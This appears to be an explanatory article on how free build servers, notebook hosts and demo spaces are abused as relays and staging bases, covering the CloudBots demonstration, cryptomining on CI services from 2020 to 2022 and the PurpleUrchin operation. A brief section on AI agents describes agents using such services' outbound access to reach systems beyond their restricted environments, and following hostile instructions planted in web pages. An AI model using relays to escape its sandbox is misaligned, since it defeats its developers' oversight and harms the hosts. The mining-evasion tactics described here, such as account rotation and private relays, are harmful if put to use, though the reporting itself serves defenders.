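# Abuse of free public computing services as relays and staging bases, from cryptominers to AI agents

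## Where strangers can run code, and why it is free

Shared public compute means services that run code or load web pages for strangers, free or nearly free. Programmers use them to test software, teachers to give a class a working programming environment, and researchers to demonstrate new AI models. The host is the company or project whose machines do the work. Because almost anyone can use the machines, some people use them in ways the host never intended, such as mining cryptocurrency at the host's expense or hiding the source of an attack. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that choose and carry out actions on a computer, also used such services to reach other systems.

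### The kinds of service

A build server, or CI runner, is a short-lived machine that compiles and tests software each time its code changes. When a volunteer proposes a fix to an open-source library, the build server fetches the new version, runs the library's tests and reports whether anything broke. GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, starts a new virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one) for nearly every such job.

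Notebook hosts serve documents, called notebooks, that mix text with code the reader can run on the spot. Google's notebook service is Colab. Another, mybinder.org, belongs to the Binder Project, a community effort that turns a folder of code into a working environment that opens from a single link. Project Jupyter's *What is the Binder Project?* gives the example of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library whose documentation includes Binder links so that readers can try the examples without installing anything.

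A demo space lets a programmer publish a small application that anybody can open in a browser. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs the best-known ones. In a post on the company's forum, *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space*, a nonprofit describes a summer camp where teenagers each build a simple chatbot and put it online in their own space. Someone who publishes an application on a host's machines this way is a tenant, and the application's visitors may be strangers to both the tenant and the host.

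Online judges grew out of programming contests. A contestant submits a program, and the judge compiles it, runs it on prepared test cases and checks the answers and the time and memory the program used. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Stanford University in 1961. The largest student contest drew over 40,000 entrants from 102 countries to its regional rounds in 2015. Universities and employers now also use online judges to mark coursework and screen job applicants.

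Code sandboxes use the same machinery without the contest. A visitor types a few lines of code into a web page and gets the result back. Programmers use one sandbox, Compiler Explorer, to see how a compiler translates their code into machine instructions. By mid-2025 it was handling 92 million compilations a year in 81 programming languages, according to *How Compiler Explorer Works in 2025*, written by its founder (Godbolt, 2025).

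Some web tools take only a page's address, open the page in a browser on their own machine, and return a screenshot, a speed measurement or a saved copy. A shopkeeper might use one to check how the shop's site looks on a phone, or how long it takes to load from another continent. These tools also let strangers run code of their choice, because most modern pages contain scripts and the tool's browser runs them.

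### Who pays, and what they give away

GitHub treats free build servers as a contribution to open-source software. Public projects have been able to use them for free since the service began in 2019, and in January 2024 GitHub doubled the size of their standard Linux and Windows machines (GitHub, 2024). When it changed its prices for other customers two years later, it kept the servers free for public projects (GitHub, 2026).

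Google says it offers Colab's free machines for teaching. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes them as "compute subsidies" meant to reach as many students and "under-resourced groups" as possible. Google also benefits commercially, because users who reach the free version's limits can buy a plan that lifts many of them. Commercial cloud companies likewise offer free trials as a cost of winning customers.

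Other hosts have nothing to sell. Donated money and cloud credits pay for mybinder.org, which runs tens of thousands of sessions a week, according to the Binder Project's *Support the project*. Supporters and sponsors cover Compiler Explorer's costs of around $3,000 a month. That comes to about four hundredths of a cent per compilation, so one more honest visitor costs almost nothing, but this no longer holds when a single visitor uses a processor all day.

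Providers can also cut back free access. Hugging Face used to let anyone run a demo space on a basic machine for free. According to its *Spaces Overview*, most spaces that run code now require a paid plan, though personal accounts in good standing may still keep up to two of one type. Users complained in a forum thread, *Official Community Complaint*, that the change was unannounced, and the company's documentation gives no reason for it.

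Processor time is the most obvious thing these hosts give away. A standard GitHub build server for a public project has four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources* describes its use as "free and unlimited". Mining turns processor time directly into money, which is why many cryptocurrency miners used free build servers between 2020 and 2022. GitHub now blocks connections from its build servers to various mining pools. The hosts also provide temporary storage, with 14 gigabytes on that build server and 50 on a basic Hugging Face space.

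Free computing services also provide two things that are easier to overlook. They give code outbound access, meaning it can contact the rest of the internet, and they give it an internet address with a good reputation. Every request to a website carries the address of the machine that sent it, and defenders judge traffic partly by that address. GitHub's Windows build servers share their address ranges with the datacentres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, so a company that blocked those ranges would also shut out many ordinary firms that rent machines there.

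A host can lose that good reputation. Part of mybinder.org runs on machines rented from Hetzner, a German hosting company that forbids port scanning (probing other machines for ways in). Yuvaraj writes in *Combating tcp scanning on mybinder.org with the tcpflowkiller* that cloud providers block a customer's access when they suspect abuse, so one visitor's scanning can make the service unavailable to everyone else.

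### Isolation and outbound access

Hosts of shared public compute put most of their security work into isolation, which keeps one user's code away from other users and from the host. Wasik and colleagues call security the key issue in designing an online judge, because online judges exist to run programs that strangers submit. Compiler Explorer runs each visitor's code inside what Godbolt calls a "tiny prison". Godbolt writes that visitors twice found gaps in the site's defences, once when it had only basic isolation, and that the team tightened the isolation afterwards.

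Isolation does not determine which outside servers the code can contact. Suppose a student opens a Colab notebook that downloads rainfall data from a weather agency. Google runs the code in a virtual machine private to the student's account, so the code cannot touch anyone else's files. But the weather agency's server receives the request from a Google address, and nothing in its records points to the student. If the notebook instead contacts the login page of a company under attack, the isolation still holds and Google's own systems are unharmed, but a Google machine has carried someone else's traffic to a target.

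A group of physicists who keep public particle-physics data at the University of Chicago wanted students to be able to load it from a teaching notebook. The notebook worked on Colab but failed on mybinder.org, as they reported in *ATLAS Open Data notebook can't reach opendata.mwt2.org from Binder*. Both services isolate their users, but mybinder.org also blocks the type of outgoing connection the Chicago server expected. Someone from mybinder.org replied that they were reluctant to allow more outgoing connections and would rather reduce outgoing traffic because of abuse, which was "inevitable" for a free service that requires no login. The physicists said they would switch to a type of connection that mybinder.org already allowed.

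How much outbound access a service needs depends on its purpose. An online judge can block all connections because a contest program needs only its test data. A build server has to download the software's dependencies, and a tool that loads web pages has to reach the web. Hugging Face lets demo spaces make ordinary web requests and blocks most other kinds of connection. This prevents some misuse, but a relay that needs only ordinary web requests can still work.

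### Relay, staging base and command channel

The vocabulary for these abuses comes from an older practice among operators of botnets, which are networks of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely. If the infected computers get their instructions from an unknown server, defenders can spot and block the connection, so operators began leaving the instructions on ordinary public websites.

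An early case came to light in August 2009, when Jose Nazario, a researcher at the network-security company Arbor Networks, found a Twitter account whose posts looked like gibberish. The posts were commands to a couple of hundred infected computers, mostly in Brazil, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs*. They sent the computers to other websites to download programs that steal banking passwords. Twitter took the account down, and Google closed a similar one on a service it owned. The botnet was tiny for its time, but Nazario points out in Datamation's *Twitter security holes red flag for IT* that its traffic looked like legitimate visits to a legitimate site and might well pass a company's defences.

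The Twitter account was a command channel, the path an operator uses to send instructions to machines and often to get results back. The websites that held the password-stealing programs were a staging base, a place outside the target where an intruder keeps files, stolen data or running programs during an operation. A relay is a machine or service that passes on traffic so that it seems to come from the relay. One service can fill several of these roles at once. Twitter was also partly a relay, since an infected computer's records would show a connection to Twitter and none to the operator.

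The practice has continued. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry *Web Service* (2020), last revised in September 2026, lists some thirty groups and malicious programs that have used public websites, including YouTube, Google Docs and GitHub, in a related way. In these cases the site holds only a pointer to the operator's real server, and the operator can change the pointer whenever defenders find that server. Much as Nazario did, MITRE explains that these sites appeal to attackers because computers inside an organisation were probably visiting them before the attack, so a few more visits do not stand out.

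A social network or document site, however, mostly stores what people post and shows it to others, so a botnet that uses one still has to do its work on infected computers. Shared public compute removes that need because the host's machines will run the code.

### CloudBots

Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar, of the security consultancy Bishop Fox, built a botnet on that principle and first showed it at the RSA Conference in February 2014. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014), Ragan said they were curious whether free cloud accounts alone could supply a botnet. They gave a fuller account on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In the abstract of that talk, *CloudBots* (2014), they put the total cost at $0 and described the botnet as "semi-legally" built. They broke many terms of service but infected nobody's computer.

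The two automated sign-ups for free accounts and trials. *CloudBot* (Peters, 2014) reports that for their demonstration they opened 1,000 accounts at roughly 150 services, including start-ups and resellers of larger clouds, and collected more than a terabyte of storage. They could have continued. Softpedia's *Cloud Botnets Used for Mining Crypto Currency* gives their estimate that the machines could have earned up to $1,750 a week by mining Litecoin, a cryptocurrency, at its 2014 price.

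Besides mining, an account at one host could be used to attack a system at another, with the first host serving as a relay. The pair could issue each new command from a different account, so defenders had no central server to shut down. The free machines also had faster connections than the usual infected home computer and were almost never offline, and antivirus software had nothing to find on them.

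Ragan and Salazar said they wanted to show defenders what an attack on their free trials looks like, and to give security testers the tools to imitate one. A demonstration by two consultants doesn't show how common the abuse was, but they had evidence that others were already abusing free trials. Some trials closed before they could test them, and one host gave suspected criminal abuse as the reason. Packet Storm's *How Hackers Hid A Money Mining Botnet In Amazons Cloud* names two companies, AppFog and Engine Yard, that shut down or switched off free options during the research.

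Stricter checks at sign-up would stop much of the automation, but they also drive away honest customers who lose patience with the form, and closing registration altogether loses even more business. Ragan and Salazar therefore proposed that hosts add the extra checks only when registrations suddenly jump.

### AI agents

The CloudBots ran scripts that two people had written in advance. An AI agent is instead a model that chooses its actions as it works. It runs a tool such as a browser or a command line, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Colab now includes an agent that, when asked to analyse a dataset, drafts a plan for the user to approve, writes and runs the code, and revises the plan if something fails. Google says this agent does not browse the internet directly but can write and run code that does. What it can reach online therefore depends on the outbound access of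 the machine it works on.

Developers, the companies that train or test AI models, normally run agents in restricted environments because nobody knows an agent's exact steps beforehand. An agent can delete the wrong files or follow hostile instructions planted in a web page. To measure how well a model can break into computers, a developer needs practice targets and needs to be sure that the model attacks nothing else. A closed environment also lets the developer repeat a test under the same conditions.

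The developer of such an environment, like the operator of a notebook host, has to decide how to isolate it and how much outbound access to allow. Isolation protects the developer's other systems. Outbound access is harder to decide because many useful tasks require an agent to install software or read documentation, so the developer has to allow some connections. If the agent can reach a service that runs code or loads pages for strangers, it can use that service's outbound access as well as its own. In July 2026, an open code-testing service became the base for an intrusion into Hugging Face, itself one of the larger hosts of shared public compute.

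## Cryptomining on free build servers, 2020 to 2022

In the autumn of 2020, six years after Ragan and Salazar's demonstration, miners began exploiting free accounts on a large scale, mostly on build servers. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* (2021) lists ten hosts they used, including GitHub, GitLab, Microsoft's Azure and several much smaller companies. Security researchers call this freejacking, the use of free accounts or trials to mine cryptocurrency at the host's expense.

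### Why miners wanted build servers

Many cryptocurrencies pay people to keep their records. Computers race to solve a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it first adds the next batch of transactions and collects newly created coins. One small machine would almost never win, so miners join a pool, which hands out pieces of the puzzle and divides the winnings according to how much work each member did. The pool sends the coins to the member's wallet address, which works like an account number.

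Mining made processor time itself worth stealing, because a mining pool pays for finished calculations no matter who owns the processor. Unlike a data thief or a spammer, a miner doesn't need a victim's data, a buyer, or recipients who fall for a message. Drew DeVault, the founder of the small code-hosting company SourceHut, made this point in his blog post *Cryptocurrency is a disaster* (2021). He wrote that before cryptocurrency, a build service mainly had to worry about nuisances such as email spam, which it could block. Attackers also regard mining as fairly harmless, with an immediate payoff, according to Aqua Security's *The New Octocat Coin*.

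Someone who mines at home pays for the computer and the electricity, which can cost more than the coins are worth. On a free build server the host pays for both, so even a slow machine makes a profit for the miner. Miners usually chose Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine without the graphics cards that build servers lack. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) reports 144 incidents of illegal mining on public infrastructure, identified in early 2018, when Monero was already the favourite.

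Rising coin prices and the decline of browser mining help to explain why the abuse grew when it did. The combined value of all cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, according to *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, a post by LayerCI, a company that ran build servers. Miners had earlier used web pages that made visitors' browsers mine. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robbery on DevOps* that updates to the main cryptocurrencies made mining too demanding for browsers, and that miners turned to free services with more powerful machines.

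Individual miners often earned little. LayerCI traced one account whose single project mined on four hosts' build servers and brought in about $77 a month when its coin was at its peak. The owner needed only a laptop and an internet connection. An engineer at CodeShip, another build service, told The Record that miners sometimes bought its cheap plans, which cost far less than renting machines directly from Amazon, and used them at full capacity.

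### Mining through proposed code changes

A volunteer who wants to improve an open-source project on GitHub copies it, edits the copy and submits a pull request asking the owner to accept the changes. In many projects, a build server automatically tested every pull request, so it ran strangers' code before anyone had reviewed it.

Miners copied a legitimate project on GitHub, added mining software to the copy's automatic tasks and proposed the result as a change to the original. GitHub then started a virtual machine to test the proposed change, and the machine began to mine. The attack worked even if the project's owner rejected the change, because the mining took place during the test.

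Justin Perdok, a Dutch security engineer whose projects attackers had abused, described the attacks in The Record's *GitHub investigating crypto-mining campaign abusing its server infrastructure* (2021). Perdok had seen a single attack launch as many as 100 miners and found an account that made hundreds of malicious proposals. A French software engineer had reported the first known case in November 2020. GitHub suspended the accounts it detected, but the attackers registered new ones.

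The attacks left the projects' own code unchanged, but their owners could still suffer. GitHub's enforcement could fall on the project that had received the proposal, although the attacker's copy had supplied the mining code. GitHub (2021) acknowledged that this could block maintainers' accounts and their legitimate changes. (A maintainer is someone who looks after an open-source project and decides which changes go in.)

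### How much mining researchers found

Many miners put the mining software in their own projects rather than other people's. GitHub gives the most free build time to public projects, which anyone can read, so researchers could find these miners by searching.

In July 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported finding over a thousand GitHub projects and more than 550 code samples that used the site's build servers for mining. Its researchers analysed dozens of the scripts. According to the report, *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines*, several accounts sent their coins to the same wallet, so either one person ran them all or a group was working together. One miner had put copies of the same instructions in several places, apparently without knowing where GitHub would look for them. GitHub had already disabled many of the projects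 the researchers examined.

Aqua, another security company, studied a few miners closely in an undated post that appears to be from 2022. Hosts limit how long a job may run and how many jobs may run at once, because tests are normally short and a faulty one could otherwise run forever. One miner ran as many jobs as allowed, each for as long as allowed. Aqua checked that miner's balance with a mining pool and found a pending reward worth about $200. In a second campaign, the operator seemed to run several GitHub accounts at once with copies of the same projects, which Aqua interpreted as a precaution against bans. By October 2022, the security company Sysdig had found PurpleUrchin, a far more automated operation that rotated accounts across several hosts (Morin, 2022, *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*).

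Li and colleagues presented the most systematic count at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022. To get paid, a miner has to specify a wallet address and the internet address of a pool, so the researchers searched for these details in GitHub projects and in the logs that build services keep of each job. They found 1,974 cases of mining, which they grouped into 30 campaigns involving 12 cryptocurrencies. One mining job had gone on for 33 months. They estimated the revenue at over $20,000 a month.

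The paper's abstract refers to 11 "mainstream" build services, while a graphic on the paper's poster shows 23 affected services. The poster also lists 607 GitHub accounts and 104 wallets, and dates the abuse from 2014 to 2021. Mining on build servers had therefore gone on for several years before hosts began to complain about it publicly. The true number of cases is probably higher than 1,974, because this kind of search misses miners who keep their wallet and pool details out of public files and logs.

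Li and colleagues also proposed a defence called Cijitter, which inserts short delays into jobs, aimed at the steady, very frequent memory use typical of mining. Cutting off every demanding job would block honest programmers too, because compiling and testing software also keeps a processor busy. A miner has to complete a series of tasks under time pressure, so the delays sharply reduce its earnings, while a programmer is barely affected if a test finishes slightly late. In their evaluation, mining became unprofitable, and 94.3% of ordinary jobs took less than 10% longer. The remaining 5.7% were slowed more, which could matter to a project that runs hundreds of tests a day.

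### What the hosts did

Travis CI had offered free builds to open-source projects since 2011, but on 2 November 2020 it began moving public projects without a subscription to a one-time allowance of about 1,000 minutes on a Linux machine. Projects could apply for more, and staff would decide case by case. In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), Travis CI blamed "significant abuse", by miners among others, for filling the queues and slowing the service for everyone. In a later post, it said it was confident it had brought the abuse under control, but gave no figures.

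The allowance covered only about five builds of EPICS, software that runs the control systems of particle accelerators. A developer pointed out on the project's mailing list that one build could take about 190 minutes. Jeff Geerling, who maintained well over a hundred projects on the service, ran out of credit before he saw the announcement. In *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench in my open source works*, he wrote that moving to GitHub's build servers would take about four weeks of the time he had for unpaid work.

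The rules also excluded some projects that most programmers would call open source. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran 33 test jobs on Travis CI for every change. They didn't qualify for the open-source allowance because companies paid for some of the work on curl. Keeping the same level of testing would have cost more than $249 a month, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Bye bye Travis CI* (2021). They left in June 2021 and moved the jobs to two other build services.

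**Azure DevOps, February and March 2021.** Microsoft's Azure DevOps had given public projects free build time since 2018. *Change in Azure Pipelines Grant for Public Projects* (Machiraju, 2021) reports that by early 2021 people were using a high percentage of new public projects for mining and other abuse. Builds took 20 to 50 percent longer as a result, according to a post on Microsoft's community site (2021), and paying customers had to wait too. On 18 February Microsoft stopped automatically giving free build time to new public projects, but existing projects kept theirs.

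The change stopped the abuse in public projects, but the miners moved to private ones. On 16 March Microsoft therefore stopped giving every new private project 1,800 free minutes a month, and asked those it turned down to fill in a form. Staff normally answered within two or three working days, according to *Change in Azure Pipelines Grant for Private Projects* (Machiraju, 2021). A student learning Azure commented under the announcement that a week had passed without a reply and that they could not practise in the meantime. Under the February post, another commenter reported that students taking one of Microsoft's own training courses could not do the exercises.

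On 22 April 2021, GitHub announced that a maintainer would have to approve a first-time contributor's change before any build server ran it, and approve it again after each revision. GitHub also shifted responsibility for abuse from the project that received the change to the account that held the attacker's copy of the project. On 1 July, after feedback from maintainers, GitHub (2021) let them adjust when approval was required.

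The rule stopped complete strangers from mining through other people's projects unnoticed. It did not affect miners who used their own projects, and Trend Micro was still finding new examples from April 2022. Volunteers had to look at each newcomer's proposal and click a button. One developer of SciPy, a scientific software library, told colleagues on its mailing list that some maintainers of large projects had complained. Gommers (2021) replied in *GitHub actions restrictions* that the rule was "a very small price to pay for free CI", whereas Travis CI's withdrawal had caused "months of pain".

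In July 2026, GitHub began using the same kind of check against a different threat, holding some suspicious jobs in public projects until a collaborator approves them. According to GitHub (2026), the aim is to stop attackers who have broken into a programmer's account from using build servers to steal more passwords and access tokens.

From 1 May 2021, SourceHut required new users to pay to run builds and gave existing users 30 days to switch. DeVault expected the change to affect about half of the people who used the build service. Miners had been opening dozens of accounts and submitting huge numbers of jobs, which left ordinary users in long queues. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) recalled periods of "near-complete outage" whenever the miners adapted to a new defence.

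Anyone who could not afford the fee could email SourceHut to ask for free service, "no questions asked". SourceHut's *builds.sr.ht migration* mentions students and people between jobs among those who had received it. Tests of a volunteer's change ran on the project owner's account, so the volunteer did not have to pay.

GitLab, the largest code-hosting site after GitHub, first tried technical repairs, such as closing gaps that let blocked users' jobs keep running. From 17 May 2021 it also required new free users to enter a valid credit or debit card before using its build servers. GitLab checked the card with a one-dollar authorisation but did not charge it. Users who had joined earlier were exempt, as were those in its education and open-source programmes. GitLab (2021) called the check imperfect but expected that making abuse harder and more expensive would reduce it. In July GitLab added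 a monthly limit on build time for new public projects.

A student who had no payment card and wasn't in the education programme lost 400 free build minutes a month. In *Changes to GitLab CI, again*, Hahnfeld (2021) explained to the developers of LilyPond, a program for printing sheet music, that such users could still publish code, report faults and discuss changes. They could also run tests on their own machines, but a beginner may not have a spare machine or know how to set one up.

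**Docker, June 2021.** Docker, whose tools package software so that it runs the same way on any computer, offered a free service that built these packages automatically. In April 2021 its build hours rose to twice the usual level. Docker had closed about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of the month, and roughly 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. On 7 June Docker (2021) announced that free builds would end on 18 June. This ended the miners' free access but gave honest users only eleven days to find a replacement. Docker promised to keep the service free for members of its open-source programme. The developers of Tuleap, an open-source tool for managing software projects, decided to stop relying on the service and build their packages on their own machines or GitHub's.

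Miners also targeted freedesktop.org, a community-run host that provides build servers for developers of Linux desktop software. Its administrators saw several mining attempts in the first week of June 2022. On 12 March 2023 the same attackers returned and took control of all its build servers, according to *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2* (2023). This suggests that mining abuse can be a security threat as well as a waste of electricity. The administrators decided to let only project members start builds from mid-April, so newcomers have to ask a member to run tests for them.

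### Whether mining ended free builds

LayerCI blamed miners for the end of free build services, and DeVault wrote that "if not for cryptocurrency, these services would still be available". Docker's announcement supports this view, since it cites mining as the reason for ending free builds and includes figures. The restrictions at Azure DevOps also closely followed miners as they moved from public to private projects. The other cases are less clear.

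LayerCI's first example is GitLab's decision in September 2020 to cut its free allowance from 2,000 minutes a month to 400. In its notice to users, GitLab instead attributed the cut to the rising cost of supporting a growing number of free accounts. ALM-Toolbox (2020), a company that works with GitLab's software, relayed GitLab's finding that 98.5% of free users stayed below 400 minutes. GitLab had been reviewing free build time since at least March 2020, when its *CI minutes for free users* (2020) presented the matter as one of efficiency. An undated proposal on GitLab's site says at the start that "free users are costly". Miners may have been among the heaviest 1.5% of users, but none of these explanations mentions them. The card check of May 2021 is the measure that GitLab clearly took because of mining.

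Travis CI was struggling commercially well before it complained about miners. GitHub announced its competing build service in October 2018. The software company Idera bought Travis CI in January 2019 and laid off many of its engineers the next month, according to Geerling's timeline. *Chronicles of CI/CD* (da Gião, Flores and colleagues, 2024), which examined the histories of nearly 200,000 GitHub projects, found that use of Travis CI peaked in 2019. The price change of November 2020 also covered builds on Apple computers and customers who ran many jobs at once, which had little to do with free accounts.

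*A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Multi-CI Service Adoption* (Ghaleb and Bin-Thalab, 2026) tracked when 135,227 projects in seven programming languages adopted or dropped a build service. In 2020, GitHub's service passed half of all first adoptions in every language. Travis CI did not change its prices until November, so for most of that year projects were choosing GitHub for other reasons. The price change, the strongest sign of abandonment in the data, then drove away many of the projects that remained. Of the projects that moved from Travis CI, 93% went to GitHub. Mining probably hastened Travis CI's retreat from open source, but the company was already losing users to a larger competitor.

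SourceHut had already planned to charge all its users eventually, so mining only brought the date forward. Microsoft's *Sprint 184 update* described the company's restrictions as temporary. But in 2025 Microsoft went further and stopped organisations without public projects on Azure DevOps from creating any. Its *Sprint 260 update* recommends GitHub for all public projects. Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018, and a wish to avoid running two free services for the same programmers explains the 2025 restriction better than mining does.

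GitHub is the strongest evidence against the claim. Miners abused its servers too, and the company reported spending thousands of hours on the problem, yet it kept builds free for public projects and later gave them larger machines. It could afford the staff and the wasted processor time, and free builds help keep programmers on its site. In May 2021, The Record similarly contrasted GitLab, which could still afford a free service, with smaller companies that could not. Mining therefore made it harder to get build time without a card, a fee or someone's approval, and it did the most damage to hosts with little money to spare. Many of their users moved to GitHub, whose service accounted for 96.4% of first adoptions in Ghaleb and Bin-Thalab's sample by 2024.

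## PurpleUrchin: mining with thousands of free accounts

The sign-up checks that hosts introduced in 2020 and 2021 made each new account slower or more expensive to open, but that matters much less when software opens the accounts. PurpleUrchin, the mining operation that Sysdig described on 25 October 2022, used software to open its accounts. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 900 at the build service Buddy and about 2,000 at Heroku, which runs customers' web applications. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the total at over 130,000.

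### How Sysdig found it

PurpleUrchin's operators split their software into containers, the kind of package that Docker's tools make. They published the templates for these containers, called images, on Docker Hub, Docker's public library.

A Sysdig tool that automatically analyses such images flagged one for suspicious behaviour. Morin recounts that the researchers became curious and looked further because the image and its publisher both had strange names ending in strings of 4s, 7s and 8s. Running the image started jobs in several GitHub projects, and those jobs fetched more images from the same publisher and began mining. The researchers eventually linked more than 130 images to the operation.

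The operators' naming habits made their accounts easy to connect. Most of the GitHub usernames that Morin lists combine the words "web", "linux" and "app" with the same few digits. The projects contained only mining instructions, and any one of them might have passed for a beginner's abandoned experiment on its own.

In an interview for TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, Morin said the operation could grow unnoticed partly because the miners had not broken into anyone's account, so nobody had complained. When miners hijack a company's cloud account, the company sees the charge on its next bill, but only the host is in a position to notice mining on free accounts.

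HKCERT's *Massive cryptomining campaign abuses free tier cloud dev resources*, which reprints an article from the news site BleepingComputer, reports that Sysdig found 300 GitHub accounts. Morin's own text gives "more than 30" and lists 42 usernames, so 300 is probably an error. The reprinted article also reports that the operation made over a million function calls (requests to run a piece of code) a day. That figure deserves less weight than the account numbers because it does not appear in Morin's text.

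### Who ran it, and for how long

Unit 42 collected more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operation's containers, along with logs showing where the operators connected from. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* calls the group Automated Libra and places it in South Africa. Neither Unit 42 nor Sysdig named any of the operators.

The oldest traces date from August 2019, more than three years before Sysdig's report, but Unit 42 has only medium confidence that the operation was running by early 2020. Heroku was one of the group's favourite hosts in 2021, and Unit 42 counted 100,723 of the group's accounts there. The group also used Togglebox, a virtual server and application host, and Sysdig found scripts for two more build services, CircleCI and Semaphore.

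At the peak, in November 2022, the group's software was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. That pace cannot have lasted, although Unit 42 in one place calls it an average. Unit 42 found three GitHub accounts created in September, 1,652 in October and 20,725 in November, according to The Hacker News (2023). The November total averages about 690 accounts a day, while the peak rate would produce between 4,320 and 7,200. Unit 42 had only a partial view of the operation, so the true numbers may be higher.

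The busiest month therefore came after Sysdig had published the group's usernames, server addresses and partly masked wallet addresses. Heroku's announcement in August that it would stop offering free plans on 28 November may help to explain the timing. The group was about to lose its largest source of free machines, so it had a reason to open accounts elsewhere. None of the researchers makes this connection.

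### What one account earned

A free GitHub account included 2,000 minutes of build time a month, or about 33 hours. Morin estimates that the group would have needed several thousand free accounts to earn $137, and that the same work would have cost a paying customer about $103,000. The $137 appears to be the price of one Monero, which TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* puts at about $150. No one found that amount in the group's wallets, and the group was mining less valuable coins.

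Morin also estimates that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month. At that rate, $103,000 covers a month's use of nearly 6,900 accounts, each earning the miners about two cents. GitHub supplied about $750 worth of computing for every dollar the miners made.

These costs are close to retail prices. GitHub charged $0.008 a minute for a Linux machine, so a customer would have paid $16 for 2,000 minutes. Morin estimated $7 to $10 a month for accounts at the other hosts, and the lower figure is the price of Heroku's cheapest paid plan. GitHub presumably spent less than the retail price on hardware and electricity, but it did not respond when TechTarget asked for comment. Dark Reading's *PurpleUrchin Gang Embraces DevOps in Massive Cloud Malware Campaign* overstates the loss by giving $100,000 for each account, when Morin's estimate is for several thousand accounts together.

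At two cents an account, the work would not be worth doing by hand. If a person needed two minutes to fill in the form and start the mining, opening 6,900 accounts would take 230 hours and bring in $137, or about 60 cents an hour. At its peak rate, the group's software could have opened them in 23 to 38 hours with nobody at the keyboard. Writing that software took effort, but the group had to do it only once, and each further account took almost no work.

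The earnings were still small. If all 20,725 GitHub accounts from November had used a full month's allowance, they would have earned a little over $400 in total, or about two cents each, from computing worth about $310,000 at Morin's price. The group also needed servers to run its own software, and these earnings would not pay for many of them.

The group seems to have left some of those bills unpaid. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid balances and believes the group opened them with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards. Unit 42 calls this tactic "play and run". *Attackers create 130k fake accounts to abuse limited-time cloud computing resources* explains that hosts usually send the bill well after the customer has used the machines, which leaves time to mine and disappear. One of the largest debts Unit 42 found was $190, which is small for a host but more than the group could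 have earned from 9,000 free GitHub accounts.

Miners have made much more money with other people's machines. In 2014, Ragan and Salazar's roughly one thousand free machines could have earned up to $1.75 each a week, by Softpedia's figures. TeamTNT, a group that mines on cloud accounts it has broken into, made at least $8,100 while its victims ran up bills of more than $430,000. Sysdig (2022) puts the cost to victims at about $53 for every dollar the group earned.

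Charles Parks, of Omaha, Nebraska, used more than $3.5 million of computing from two large cloud providers to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency, or less than four dollars of computing for each dollar mined. He allegedly opened several accounts under invented identities, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million*. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. Both companies had a strong reason to investigate Parks because he took so much computing from each, whereas PurpleUrchin took a few dollars' worth at a time through each of many thousands of accounts.

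PurpleUrchin's ratio is so poor mainly because free machines are small and their ordinary processors mine slowly. Free trials that include graphics cards are worth more to a miner. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes a miner, probably in Indonesia, who got into Google's machine-learning service through free online courses, created fake accounts automatically, and ran dozens of machines on each. Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, guesses that each machine earned a dollar or two before the trial ran out, which is at least fifty times what PurpleUrchin could expect from a whole GitHub account.

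The figure of $53 lost per dollar earned, which Clark attributes to PurpleUrchin, comes from Sysdig's work on TeamTNT. Morin's numbers for PurpleUrchin give a ratio about fourteen times as high. The ratio makes no difference to the miner, because the host bears the whole cost.

### Why closing accounts did not stop it

Hosts normally respond to abuse by closing the account responsible. This works against someone who depends on the account, such as a student with years of projects, but PurpleUrchin's operators expected to lose theirs. They used each GitHub project for a day or two, then moved on to another. Some projects disappeared while Sysdig was watching, and Morin could not tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the free allowance. In either case, the group had new accounts ready.

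The group also kept the parts of its operation separate. One container opened accounts, another started the mining jobs and others did the mining. A private web page showed the operators which machines were working and how much they had earned, and other software sold the coins on cryptocurrency exchanges. Unit 42 explains that if any part failed or a host shut it down, the group could replace it without disturbing the rest.

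In the latest version that Unit 42 examined, the software that opened GitHub accounts ran on Togglebox's machines, so GitHub could close the accounts it found but could not shut down the software. GitHub, Heroku and Buddy each saw only the accounts on their own service. Sysdig and Unit 42 could see the connections because they started from the containers, which held the tools for several services.

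Hosts can block the addresses of known mining pools, but the PurpleUrchin group had its miners send their work through its own relay. The build server's records therefore showed a connection to an unfamiliar machine, and the wallet addresses stayed on the relay. A search for wallet and pool addresses, like the one by Li and colleagues, would probably have missed most of this operation.

A shared relay is also a weakness, because it links accounts that otherwise look unrelated. A host that finds many new accounts contacting the same unknown server, or fetching images from the same publisher, can close them all at once. This would have disrupted the group more than losing accounts one by one, but probably not for long, because the group used more than 40 wallets and had replaced its recognisable names with random ones by the time of Unit 42's analysis.

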